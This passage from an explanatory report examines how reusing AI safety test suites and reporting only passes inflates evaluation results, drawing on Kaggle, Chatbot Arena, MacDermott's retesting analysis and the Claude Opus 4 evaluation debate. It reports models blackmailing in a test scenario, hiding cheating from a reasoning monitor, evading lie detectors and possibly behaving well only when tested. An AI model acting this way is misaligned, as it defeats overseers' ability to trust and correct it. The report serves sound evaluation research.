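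As Recht and colleagues point out, this experiment can't rule out that reuse had inflated every program's score by about the same amount. This would hardly matter in a contest, because the ranking would stay the same. But safety evaluations often compare a score with a fixed limit, so inflated scores could let an unsafe model pass.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The competition platform Kaggle avoids the problem of harder images by splitting each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set but see only their public score. The private score determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

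In most of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points, and either score was equally likely to be the higher one. One competition drew 35,247 submissions, and even the top tenth showed little sign of overfitting. In another, the top submissions' public scores were about 1 point higher than their private scores. A finer statistical analysis found more gaps than chance alone should produce, especially among the best submissions, but these gaps were small.

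Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the split was not properly random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had 90, 100 or 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions, and suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. Safety evaluators can't set such cases aside so easily, because many of their suites have a few hundred closely related prompts.

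Kaggle's rules also discourage overfitting, since an entrant who fits the public part too closely will lose on the private part. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, reports that overfitting still happens sometimes and therefore scores the agents against the private results. A developer who uses the same safety suite for feedback and for the final evaluation does not have this incentive to avoid overfitting.

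### Tuning on the test deliberately

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this practice, which textbooks forbid, inflates test scores. *Hyperparameters* are settings that a program's makers choose before training, such as how fast it learns. In each run, the team trained 30 versions of a program with random settings and picked the best version twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test. The inflation is the difference between the two picks' test scores. The team did 30 runs for each of 40 combinations of program and benchmark, training 36,000 models in total. These are the results for three of the five benchmarks.

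| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.12 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 4,000 | 1.13 points | 41% |
| MRPC (pairs of sentences) | 4,076 | 1.28 points | 13% |

The inflation was statistically significant in all 40 combinations but usually smaller than the normal variation between runs. It changed the rankings on only two of the five benchmarks, where a single pair of neighbouring programs swapped places.

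Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and that researchers should admit it openly. This seems right for a leaderboard, but tuning on the test can change the outcome when there is a pass mark. The largest MNIST-1D program averaged 64.6% when the team tuned it on validation data and 65.6% when they tuned it on the test. If the pass mark had been 65%, the program would have passed only when tuned on the test.

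Random search also makes little use of feedback, because the settings for one version don't depend on how earlier versions scored. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied AI agents that used each result to decide what to try next. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus and built models for eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether a new model had beaten their previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. In another experiment, a second agent summarised the first one's method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, without access to the validation data, could largely match the original performance from that summary, which was too short to include much about the quirks of particular test items.

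The agents overfitted much more when the team gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. They recorded 102 new best scores, and in 38 of these cases the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. This time the advantage disappeared when another agent rebuilt the model from a short summary. The instruction was extreme, but the experiment shows that how much the same agents overfit depends on what they see and what they are trying to achieve.

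### Why ordinary reuse did so little harm

One reason is that programs built in similar ways make similar mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet programs in pairs. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If programs fail on the same images, a test set that happens to be easy raises all their scores together, so picking the highest scorer inflates the result less.

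Suppose a team tests 20 programs, each with a true accuracy of 75%, on 1,000 items and keeps the one with the best score. If the programs' mistakes are independent, the winner's score will be about 2.6 points too high on average. If every pair of programs agrees on 85% of the items, it will be about 1.6 points too high.

The number of possible answers also affects how much reuse can inflate a score. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt tested their theorem about labels by attacking ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions on 50,000 images. The coin-toss vote gains about 7 points on a two-label test with the same ratio of submissions to items. The comparison is rough, because the ImageNet attack started with a program that was already right on about three-quarters of the images. With many labels, learning that a guess was wrong reveals little about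 which label is right. The attack worked best when it considered only the few most likely labels for each image, which brings the problem closer to a choice between two.

### Choosing among private attempts

The best-known evidence that reuse can mislead comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site converts the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. By their count, Google tested 10 private versions between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27.

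Many of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. To measure the advantage, they entered one model twice without telling the site that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance explains the gap between them. A company that can publish the higher of two such scores still benefits from chance without improving its model.

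People dispute the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper summarizes it inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal of the simulation, reports negligible differences among 50 identical entries and puts the effect at about a tenth of the claimed size. The live test suggests an effect between these estimates. If its margins of error are ordinary 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. When the versions differ, part of the winner's lead is real, provided the company releases the version it tested. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires companies to confirm in writing that they do so.

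LMArena, the site's operator, argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the selection bias vanishes rapidly because visitors keep casting new votes. That is a good defence for a ranking with new prompts every day, but a fixed safety suite gets no new data that could correct a lucky score.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared language models on GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and on a newly written equivalent. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The models most likely to reproduce the old problems tended to drop the most, so leaked test items probably explain part of the inflation.

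Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that the older findings don't carry over to generative AI, mainly because of leakage. Most of them worked at Kaggle, and they were deeply surprised that reuse had done so little harm on their platform, though they accept that result. But they found that every major language model they tested had detailed information on the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. They would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model. They recommend competitions like Kaggle's, which suits their employer, but their concern about leakage is well founded.

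### How safety suites differ

All of these studies measured accuracy or users' preferences, so applying them to safety suites is an inference. The inference is strongest for the effect of test size. Small test sets explained most of the outliers on Kaggle, and in the hyperparameter experiment inflation was larger on smaller datasets. The largest safety suite Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, about a fifth of the recommended minimum, and *ReSI* used 50. Outside safety, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest for AI systems, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after giving out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

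A small inflation in results matters more when failures are rare. An error of less than 1 percentage point hardly matters for a program that is right 75% of the time. But suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and keeps the one that does best on 1,000 prompts. If the versions fail independently, the winner will give an average of 4.6 harmful answers on those prompts, a measured rate of 0.46%. That is only about half a percentage point too low, but it is less than half the true rate.

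Successive versions of a model probably share many of their failures, which would reduce this effect. Overall agreement can't show whether they do, because two models that each fail on 1% of prompts agree on 98% of them even if they never fail on the same prompt. An evaluator has to compare the failures item by item.

Having only two possible labels raises the risk that reuse will inflate results for safety filters. This matters less in a test that contains only harmful requests, because everyone already knows that the model should refuse them all, and only the prompts are secret.

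A larger difference is that Kaggle entrants see one number, while safety staff usually see a score for each category of harm and often read the answers. Blum and Hardt suggested that single scores do little damage because researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best, which has much the same effect as their Ladder. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection weakens when a test has several criteria, because many models can then each be the best in some respect.

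They attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for deciding which of two models should answer each prompt, then combined the rules by majority vote. Under the narrower kind of feedback, the attacker learned only about new records in the overall score. Under the richer kind, it saw the per-task scores of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. In the table, the score gap is the difference between scores on reused and held-out data that only a tenth of trials exceeded. A false win means the attacker came first on the reused data but not on the held-out data.

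| Benchmark | Score gap, overall records | Score gap, task scores | False wins, overall records | False wins, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks, far more than any safety team would. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. But full transcripts contain much more information than task scores do.

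Training aimed at the failures may inflate scores the most, although the evidence is indirect. Safety teams study what went wrong and retrain the model to prevent it, whereas Kaggle entrants never see the correct answers to the test items. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data used to train their models from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on a separate test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they improved little on other tasks. A model retrained on failures from a safety suite could likewise become much safer on prompts in the style of that suite but only slightly safer on others, and its score would then exaggerate how much safer it had become overall.

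Reuse is less of a risk for safety evaluations in some ways. A safety team might go through ten rounds, whereas one of the Kaggle competitions drew about 35,000 submissions. Some improvements are also too large for reuse to explain, such as the fall from 72% to 4% on one attack in *ReSI*. And in a test of dangerous abilities, overfitting usually makes the model look more capable than it is, which is the safer kind of error.

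Experience with accuracy benchmarks is therefore good evidence that a reused safety suite can still detect large improvements and rank models roughly in the right order. But it gives little support for concluding that a model meets a 1% limit on failures when the model failed on 0.5% of a small suite and its developers have been reading the transcripts for a year.

### A study that would settle the question

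A direct test would repeat the ImageNet experiment with a safety suite. Evaluators would write new prompts to the same specification as the old ones, keep them secret from developers, and run them on models whose developers had worked with the old prompts for several rounds. If a model fails on 1% of the old prompts and 3% of the new ones, either its old score was inflated or the new prompts are harder.

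To tell which, the evaluators also need control models whose developers never used the old suite. Suppose the controls fail on 2% of the old prompts and 2.5% of the new ones. The new prompts are then somewhat harder, but that would only explain a rise from 1% to about 1.25%, so most of the rise to 3% would come from reuse or leakage.

For a new suite, Kaggle's design is cleaner. The evaluators write twice as many prompts as they need and seal a random half before anyone tests a model. The two halves differ only by chance, so any gap over the rounds that is too large to be chance comes from what developers did with the open half. Detecting the difference between a failure rate of 1% on the open half and 2% on the sealed half, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 1,800 independent prompts in each half. Detecting the difference between 0.1% and 0.2% takes about 18,500 in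 each.

The evaluators could also randomly assign development teams to different kinds of feedback, with some learning only whether they passed and others reading full transcripts. Comparing the gaps would show how much each kind of feedback inflates the score. The same grader should score both halves, and anyone who rereads the answers should not know which half they came from. Under the leakage rule that Sculley and colleagues propose, prompts count as leaked once the evaluators send them to a developer's model, so each round would also need its own sealed portion.

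If the gap between failure rates on sealed and open prompts stayed close to zero even for teams that read the transcripts, evaluators could reuse their suites far more freely than the theory allows. If the failure rate on sealed prompts were two or three times the rate on open ones, a pass on a reused suite would need a much wider margin below the limit.

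## Does it matter how many attempts came before the pass?

When a developer reports that a model passed its safety tests, readers seldom learn how many failures came before the pass, whether with earlier models or earlier versions of the tests. How much the missing count matters depends on what the developer changed after each failure, so people who think it makes the pass nearly worthless and people who think it hardly matters can both be right.

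### The argument about Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic tested *snapshots* of Claude Opus 4, copies saved during the later part of its training, for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Anthropic's system card describes several rounds of fixes before the final version. The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist argued that this made the final results weak evidence. If a company keeps adjusting the training until a snapshot passes most of the tests, whatever it releases will have passed most of them. A bad model could pass by learning to behave well only in the kinds of situation the tests cover, or by recognising tests and behaving well until release. Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was deceptive in this way, but found little in the system card to rule it out.

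The outside evidence had a similar gap because Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, examined an early snapshot but not the released model. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot. Anthropic attributed the findings largely to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions, a problem it says it later mostly fixed. The blog post *notes on claude 4 system card* argues that a second outside assessment would have been almost as valuable as the first.

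A contributor to Anthropic's assessment replied that nostalgebraist had misdescribed the process. The team had mostly searched for new inputs that made the model misbehave, instead of rerunning a fixed set. It had also left some bad behaviour largely alone. For example, when the model blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario, the team didn't train it on similar scenarios because it thought that would be too narrow a fix. The contributor accepted nostalgebraist's description for more routine behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and added that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. The case for release rested mainly on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe.

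Another co-author said the team had tracked which tests influenced the training and gave more weight to the others, though it had not reserved any for the end.

The system card partly supports this reply. Anthropic reported blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario, a result it would not have had to report if it had kept going until every test came out clean. But the first contributor also conceded that the same problem recurs in the search for new failures. A team that retrains until its best attackers find nothing has still stopped because it got the result it wanted.

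### Four routes to a pass

Matt MacDermott published an example in March 2025 that helps quantify this. A developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, but only 10% of them produce an *aligned* model, one with the goals its developer intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose the developer trains a model, discards it if it fails and trains another from a different idea. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned and 900 are not. If 90 of each group pass the test, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer needs between five and six tries on average, but a model that passes on the twentieth try has the same 50% chance as one that passes on the first, because the 19 failures belonged to other models.

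Suppose the developer keeps the same model and revises the test each time the model fails, up to ten versions, then reports a pass if the model passes any version. If the versions make mistakes independently, an aligned model is almost certain to pass at least one. A misaligned model fails all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so it passes at least one 65% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, about 100 aligned and 586 misaligned ones pass, so a passing model has only a 15% chance of being aligned.

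The developer could instead alter the model just enough to get it past the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails is a small adjustment away from a misaligned model that passes. All 1,000 models then pass, and 100 of them are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is 10%, the same as before testing. MacDermott notes that this result isn't purely mathematical, since nobody can be sure how a penalty for failing will change training.

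To show why discarding differs from altering, MacDermott imagines two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Both use the same test, translating one sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate it, so the first person to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by gets a chatbot to translate it.

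A developer can also run a second test on any model that passes the first. Suppose the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's errors. When the developer tried a new model each time, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models passed the first test. Of these, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned models also pass the second, so the chance that a model passing both tests is aligned rises to 90%.

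| How the first pass came about | Chance of being aligned after the first pass | After also passing a second, independent test |
|---|---|---|
| New model after each failure | 50% | 90% |
| One model, up to ten versions of the test | 15% | 61% |
| Model altered until it passed | 10% | 50% |

A developer who fails the second test and then starts revising it, or training against it, loses the benefit shown in the last column.

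### When failures are related

The first of these results depends on knowing that exactly 10% of ideas work, so the developer learns nothing about the remaining ideas when one fails. A commenter on MacDermott's post pointed out that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, since many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard.

Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas work. A model that passes after five failures has a 34% chance of being aligned, and this falls to 19% after ten failures and 3% after twenty. The number of attempts now matters a great deal, even though every attempt used a new model and an unchanged test.

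Snapshots from one training run share nearly everything, so testing them is much closer to testing one model repeatedly than to testing separate draws from a list. This similarity can also help the developer. Anthropic's second co-author argued that if Claude Opus 4 had been hiding bad goals, it would very likely have slipped up during development, and the team had tested early snapshots as well as similar past models. The argument is reasonable, since a weaker model should be worse at hiding, but it requires the developer to look at the results for every snapshot, including the failures.

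Results from different tests can be correlated too. The 90% figure assumes that only a tenth of the misaligned models that passed the first test will pass the second. If both tests use the same judge model or the same style of invented scenario, a misaligned model that passed one is more likely to pass the other.

| Misaligned models that pass the second test, having passed the first | Chance that a model passing both is aligned |
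|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% |

Shared blind spots have the opposite effect when a developer keeps revising the test for one model. If ten versions all miss the same things, a misaligned model doesn't get ten separate chances to pass, so a pass is stronger evidence than the 15% calculation suggests. In the extreme case, where the ten tests are identical and always give the same result, the chance is back at 50% because the developer has effectively run one test, and all of that test's blind spots remain.

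### What prompted the revision

A long list of revisions looks suspicious, and their number matters if the developer revises the test only after failures and stops at the first pass.

| Versions the developer is willing to try on one model | Chance that a model reported as passing is aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 15% |
| No limit | 10% |

But suppose an evaluator replaces the test every month, whatever the results, and has promised to report only the version in force on the release date. Even if the test has changed ten times, the pass still gives a 50% chance, because no failure caused any of the changes. Another team revises its test only once, after the model fails, by removing the items the model failed. Any model will pass a test revised like that, so the chance is 10%. That one revision does as much damage as an unlimited number of honest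 retests. An outsider who can learn only one fact about a revised test should therefore ask what prompted the revisions rather than how many there were.

If the developer publishes the failures too, a reader can make a better estimate. When a model fails one version and then passes an equally good one, the two results cancel out and the chance of alignment is 10%. When it fails two versions and passes a third, the chance is 1.2%. The 15% figure averages over models that passed immediately and models that passed after many failures, and it is the best estimate a reader can make when the developer reports only the pass. The developer could make a much better one by counting every result, since ten independent tests of this quality would nearly always settle whether the model was aligned.

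Sometimes the version of the test that a model failed was broken. If aligned and misaligned models failed it equally often, the failure is not evidence of misalignment, and dropping it loses no information. To show that the test was broken, the developer has to use a check that would have given the same result if the model had passed, as Zhang and colleagues did by counting the labels in their benchmarks.

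### Why statisticians disagree about stopping

Statisticians have long argued about whether it matters why someone stopped collecting data. The evaluator in the discussion of clinical trials ran 299 prompts, saw one harmful answer, then ran 174 more and saw no others. *Frequentists* judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many uses. They object to the extension because it raises the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate from the advertised 5% to 7.6%.

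*Bayesians* start with a probability for each hypothesis, called a *prior*, and update it on the data. For them the extension makes no difference. If the harm rate is *p*, the probability of these results is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁷², whether the evaluator planned 473 prompts from the beginning or added some later. A Bayesian who started by treating every harm rate as equally likely would put the probability of a rate above 1% at 4.9%. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that even undisclosed decisions to stop early or continue do no harm, provided that the analyst reports a *Bayes factor*. This is a likelihood ratio that uses the prior to average over a hypothesis's possible values when it allows more than one.

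The two schools still disagree largely because they are answering different questions. A regulator writing one rule for fifty developers needs to know how often the rule will clear an unsafe model, which is the frequentist question. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model wants to know how likely that model is to be unsafe, given everything observed.

The Bayesian answer is only as reliable as the prior, and this matters more when the results determine when an experiment stops. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated 40,000 experiments, half with a real effect and half without. Each stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. The reported odds were still accurate. For example, among experiments that reported odds of about 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as its rival. Rouder concluded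 that stopping early is not a problem for Bayesians.

However, Rouder had drawn the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. Many researchers instead use a default prior chosen for convenience, as de Heide and Grünwald (2017) point out in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They applied a stricter check, which was whether the odds stay accurate when the true value of a parameter is held fixed. With early stopping, the odds failed this check for every kind of default prior except one special type. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) separates three meanings of the claim that Bayesian methods can handle early stopping. It can mean that the calculation does not depend on the stopping rule, that the reported odds are accurate on average over the prior, or that the method also limits false positives in the frequentist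 sense. An evaluator who relies on the claim should say which meaning they intend.

The 4.9% above came from a default prior of this kind. Under that prior, a model that gives harmful answers to half of all prompts is no less plausible than one that almost never does, which is unrealistic. MacDermott's 10% is also a prior, and no developer has measured the real figure.

### Selective reporting misleads both schools

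The Bayesian argument about stopping applies to someone who keeps all the data. *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (Giordano, 2025) traces its popular form to a 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage. They claimed only that the whole sequence of observations means the same whether or not the researcher planned its length, as long as the stopping rule was sure to be met eventually. The most serious example they could think of where the reason for stopping does matter was a naturalist who tries to count lions at a watering hole and has to flee from them before counting any.

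A more serious example is someone who repeats an experiment until it gives the desired result and then reports only that one. Giordano shows that the correct calculation divides the usual probability of the result by the probability that anything would have been reported:

P(result | hypothesis, reported) = P(result | hypothesis) / P(reportable result | hypothesis).

If only one narrow range of results counts as reportable, the reported result is equally likely under every hypothesis, and a Bayesian is left with the prior. The same thing happens when a developer puts no limit on the number of test versions. Aligned and misaligned models are both certain to pass eventually, so a reader who hears only about the pass is left with the original 10%.

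If a model failed twice and then passed, a Bayesian and a frequentist who knew all three results could still disagree about how to interpret them, but neither would judge the model by the pass alone.

In *Posterior-Hacking*, Simonsohn (2014) compared how often flexible analysis produces false positives with *p*-values and with Bayes factors. He simulated studies with no real effect in which a researcher could add data after looking at the results, choose among three outcome measures, drop a condition and remove outliers. A researcher willing to do all four got a *p*-value below 0.01 in 20.1% of cases and a Bayes factor above 3, a common Bayesian standard for evidence of an effect, in 20.8%.

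Bayesians have also disagreed about whether to correct for selection, and their disagreement mirrors the difference between trying new models and retesting one. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that Bayesians need no correction for choosing what to study after seeing the data, because their conclusions already take all the data into account. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows that whether they need one depends on how the selection works.

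Suppose students' abilities are scattered around zero, an exam score is ability plus luck that varies just as much, and a university admits everyone who scores above zero. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should estimate that student's ability at 0.5. The estimate would be the same if the university admitted everybody, since each student took the exam once. But if each student could resit the exam, with the same ability and new luck each time, until they scored above zero, and then showed only that last score, the professor should estimate the ability of a student with a score of 1 at just 0.10.

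Yekutieli also tested the effect of a poor prior by simulating 100,000 quantities. Intervals from a flat prior contained the true value 95% of the time overall, as intended, but only 65% of the time for the 932 quantities that looked most interesting. Intervals from the correct prior remained accurate for those quantities too.

Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, recommend making the correction even when it isn't clear which kind of selection has taken place. For AI testing, that means treating a series of snapshots as one model tested many times, unless the developer can show that they are independent candidates.

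### Rare successes and weak tests

MacDermott's argument for discarding failed models is much weaker if aligned models are rare or the test is poor, as MacDermott concedes. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. MacDermott suggests that several decent, independent tests could substitute for one very good one. If each test were as weak as the one in this example, a model would have to pass seven before it was more likely aligned than not, and ten before the chance of alignment reached 90%.

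MacDermott also grants that developers don't pick new ideas at random. They use earlier models' scores to decide what to try next, and usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. MacDermott thinks ordinary development is still plausibly closer to trying random ideas than to training directly on the test, and the small effects of test reuse on Kaggle and ImageNet fit that view.

Cost is another obstacle. With MacDermott's original numbers, a developer who can afford to train three models has a 55% chance that all three will fail. A company that has already spent heavily on training will find it far more attractive to repair the last model or revise the test than to start again.

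### Training on a safety measure or holding it back

According to one reply to MacDermott, some measures of alignment do more good when used in training than when held back for testing. The chance that a passing model is aligned depends on the share of tested models that are aligned and how well the test separates them from the rest. Training on a measure makes it a worse test, but it may also raise the share of aligned models.

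In MacDermott's example, half of the models that pass are aligned if the developer tries new models. Suppose the developer instead trains on the test, so that every model passes afterwards. Training still gives a better result if it raises the share of aligned models above 50%. If training only weakens the test, so that 30% of misaligned models pass instead of 10%, raising the share to 25% is enough to match trying new models.

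A developer with two independent tests can train on one and evaluate with the other. Suppose that training on the first test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30% but makes that test useless for evaluation. A model that then passes the second test has a 79% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs about three attempts to get a model that passes. If the developer instead keeps both tests out of training and requires a model to pass both, that chance rises to 90%, but a pass takes about eleven attempts. If each attempt costs a billion dollars, few companies will choose the second approach.

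Early evidence is mixed on whether training on a measure produces better models or better-hidden faults. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 overview, describes an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and the training penalised signs of cheating on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing this in its reasoning. In another experiment, the research group FAR trained models using a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when the training method kept the model close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. Training on a weak measure can therefore be worse than not training on it, yet developers are most tempted to patch a model against weak measures.

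The overview recommends training on some measures and holding back others, chosen so that the two groups fail in different ways. For example, a developer might train a model against a fixed probe of its internal state, then build a new probe to evaluate it. Although the two probes are not fully independent, the new one may still detect faults that the model learned to hide from the old one. Timing also matters, because asking a model whether it is aligned may be useful early in training, while the model is too weak to lie convincingly, but useless once training is complete.

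Nostalgebraist wanted Anthropic to reserve some tests and run them only on the final model, but pointed out that if the model fails, the company will try to repair it, and the reserved test will then have guided the training like the others. A developer who reserves only one test therefore has none left for the repaired model.

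## Safeguards compared, with a worked plan for five rounds

A developer who expects the first model to fail can plan how to test the repaired one before any testing starts. The plan has to state how many rounds there may be, which prompts each round uses and what the developer learns after a failure. It can include seven safeguards.

| Safeguard | Error it limits | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
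| Sealed set used once | Fitting the model or the test to particular prompts | A new set for every verdict | The model fails, and the developer repairs it and wants to use the set again |
| Sealed set reused, with only pass or fail returned | The same, over a planned number of rounds | A stricter standard in each round, and no clues for repair | Scores, hints or transcripts reach the developer |
| Fresh prompts each round | Fitting to old prompts, and leaks of old prompts | Writing and checking new prompts | New prompts are easier, and nobody does a bridging run |
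| Written rule for revisions | Changes made because a result was unwelcome | Planning time, and delay when a needed change falls outside the rule | The rule is vague, or nobody foresaw the fault |
| Public change log | Hidden attempts and hidden revisions | Staff time and some embarrassment | The developer leaves runs out |
| Outside custodian | Leaks, and verdicts by people who want to launch | Contracts, code review, secure hardware | The custodian depends on the developer for money or access |
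| Blind scoring of disputed answers | Bias in overturning failures | Expert readers | Readers recognise the model, or see only answers the grader flagged |

Sealed and fresh prompts let an evaluator calculate a limit on false clearance. Rules, logs, custodians and blind scoring don't provide such a limit, but without them the calculated limit is often wrong. For example, a 5% limit means little if the developer's staff can overturn any failure they dislike.

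### One plan, two ways to spend 1,000 prompts

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 sealed prompts and a developer wants up to five attempts. Testing stops at the first pass, and a model passes a round only if none of its answers is harmful. The evaluator accepts a total false-clearance risk of 5%, divided equally into 1% per round.

The evaluator could use 200 fresh prompts in each round. A model with harm rate *p* gives no harmful responses to 200 prompts with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which equals 1% when *p* is 1 − 0.01^(1/200), or about 2.3%. A pass therefore supports the claim that the harm rate is below 2.3%. After a failure, the developer may read all 200 transcripts, because nobody will use those prompts again.

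Or the evaluator could use all 1,000 prompts in every round and tell the developer only "pass" or "fail". A round with no harmful responses then gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 1 − 0.01^(1/1,000), or about 0.46%, five times lower from the same prompts.

Reusing the sealed prompts does no damage here because the developer gets another round only after failing every earlier one. By the counting argument behind REUSE, the five models the developer would build if every round ended in failure form a list fixed in advance. The sealed prompts affect only how far down that list the developer gets. Each unsafe model on the list has at most a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that any unsafe model on it passes is at most 5%.

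Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, analyze the more general case where the developer keeps submitting changes after an approval. Each round after the first can then follow either an approval or a rejection, so five rounds involve 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible tests instead of five. If the evaluator splits the 5% error allowance equally among them, a clean result on 1,000 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.64% on the harm rate.

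Their simulations also show that limiting feedback to pass or fail isn't enough. A simulated developer proposed 50 changes to a medical-style prediction model, all of which made it worse, and learned only whether each one passed on the same 100 records. When each change was tested at the 10% level without correcting for reuse of the records, at least one passed in 75% of runs. Every correction the team tried kept that rate at the intended 10%.

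Dividing the error equally across rounds is stricter than necessary when successive models are similar, since they tend to pass or fail together. Feng and colleagues describe corrections that use this similarity. In the five-round plan, such a correction could at best lower the bound from 0.46% to 0.30%, the bound from a single test at the 5% level.

Requiring no harmful answers on 1,000 prompts is a strict standard, since a model needs a true harm rate of about 0.07% for an even chance of passing. If a harm-rate limit of 2.3% is good enough, the evaluator can keep the reused set and allow up to 12 harmful answers in each round, still at the 1% level. This also causes fewer needless delays, because a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass nearly every time, whereas it would have only a 37% chance of giving no harmful answers on 200 fresh prompts.

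All of this assumes the prompts are independent. If they come in groups of ten related prompts, as in Kaur's example, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.46% to about 0.87%.

### What the developer may learn after a failure

The bound stays low only if the custodian reports nothing but "fail". Any further detail creates more possible histories, and the evaluator has to divide the 5% among them.

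| What the developer learns after each failed round | Bound from a clean result in round five |
|---|---|
| "Fail" | 0.46% |
| "Fail", and whether it was close | 0.64% |
| The number of harmful answers | 3.0% |
| Which prompts failed | 94% |

With the exact count, the reused set is already worse than five fresh ones. Once the team sees transcripts, the guarantee is gone.

For example, a model might give harmful answers to 2% of prompts and fail 20 of the 1,000 in the test. The team reads those 20 transcripts and trains the model to refuse those requests. If the training works on them and changes nothing else, the model gives no harmful answers in the next round, and the evaluator reports a harm rate below 0.46%, although the true rate is still almost exactly 2%. This error can occur without any cheating, and the report is still wrong if the training also halves the harm rate on other prompts,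 because the true rate is then 1%.

Developers need to see failures. One option is to keep the test set sealed and give them a separate development set from the same source. At a harm rate of 1%, 1,000 development prompts would produce about ten failures to study.

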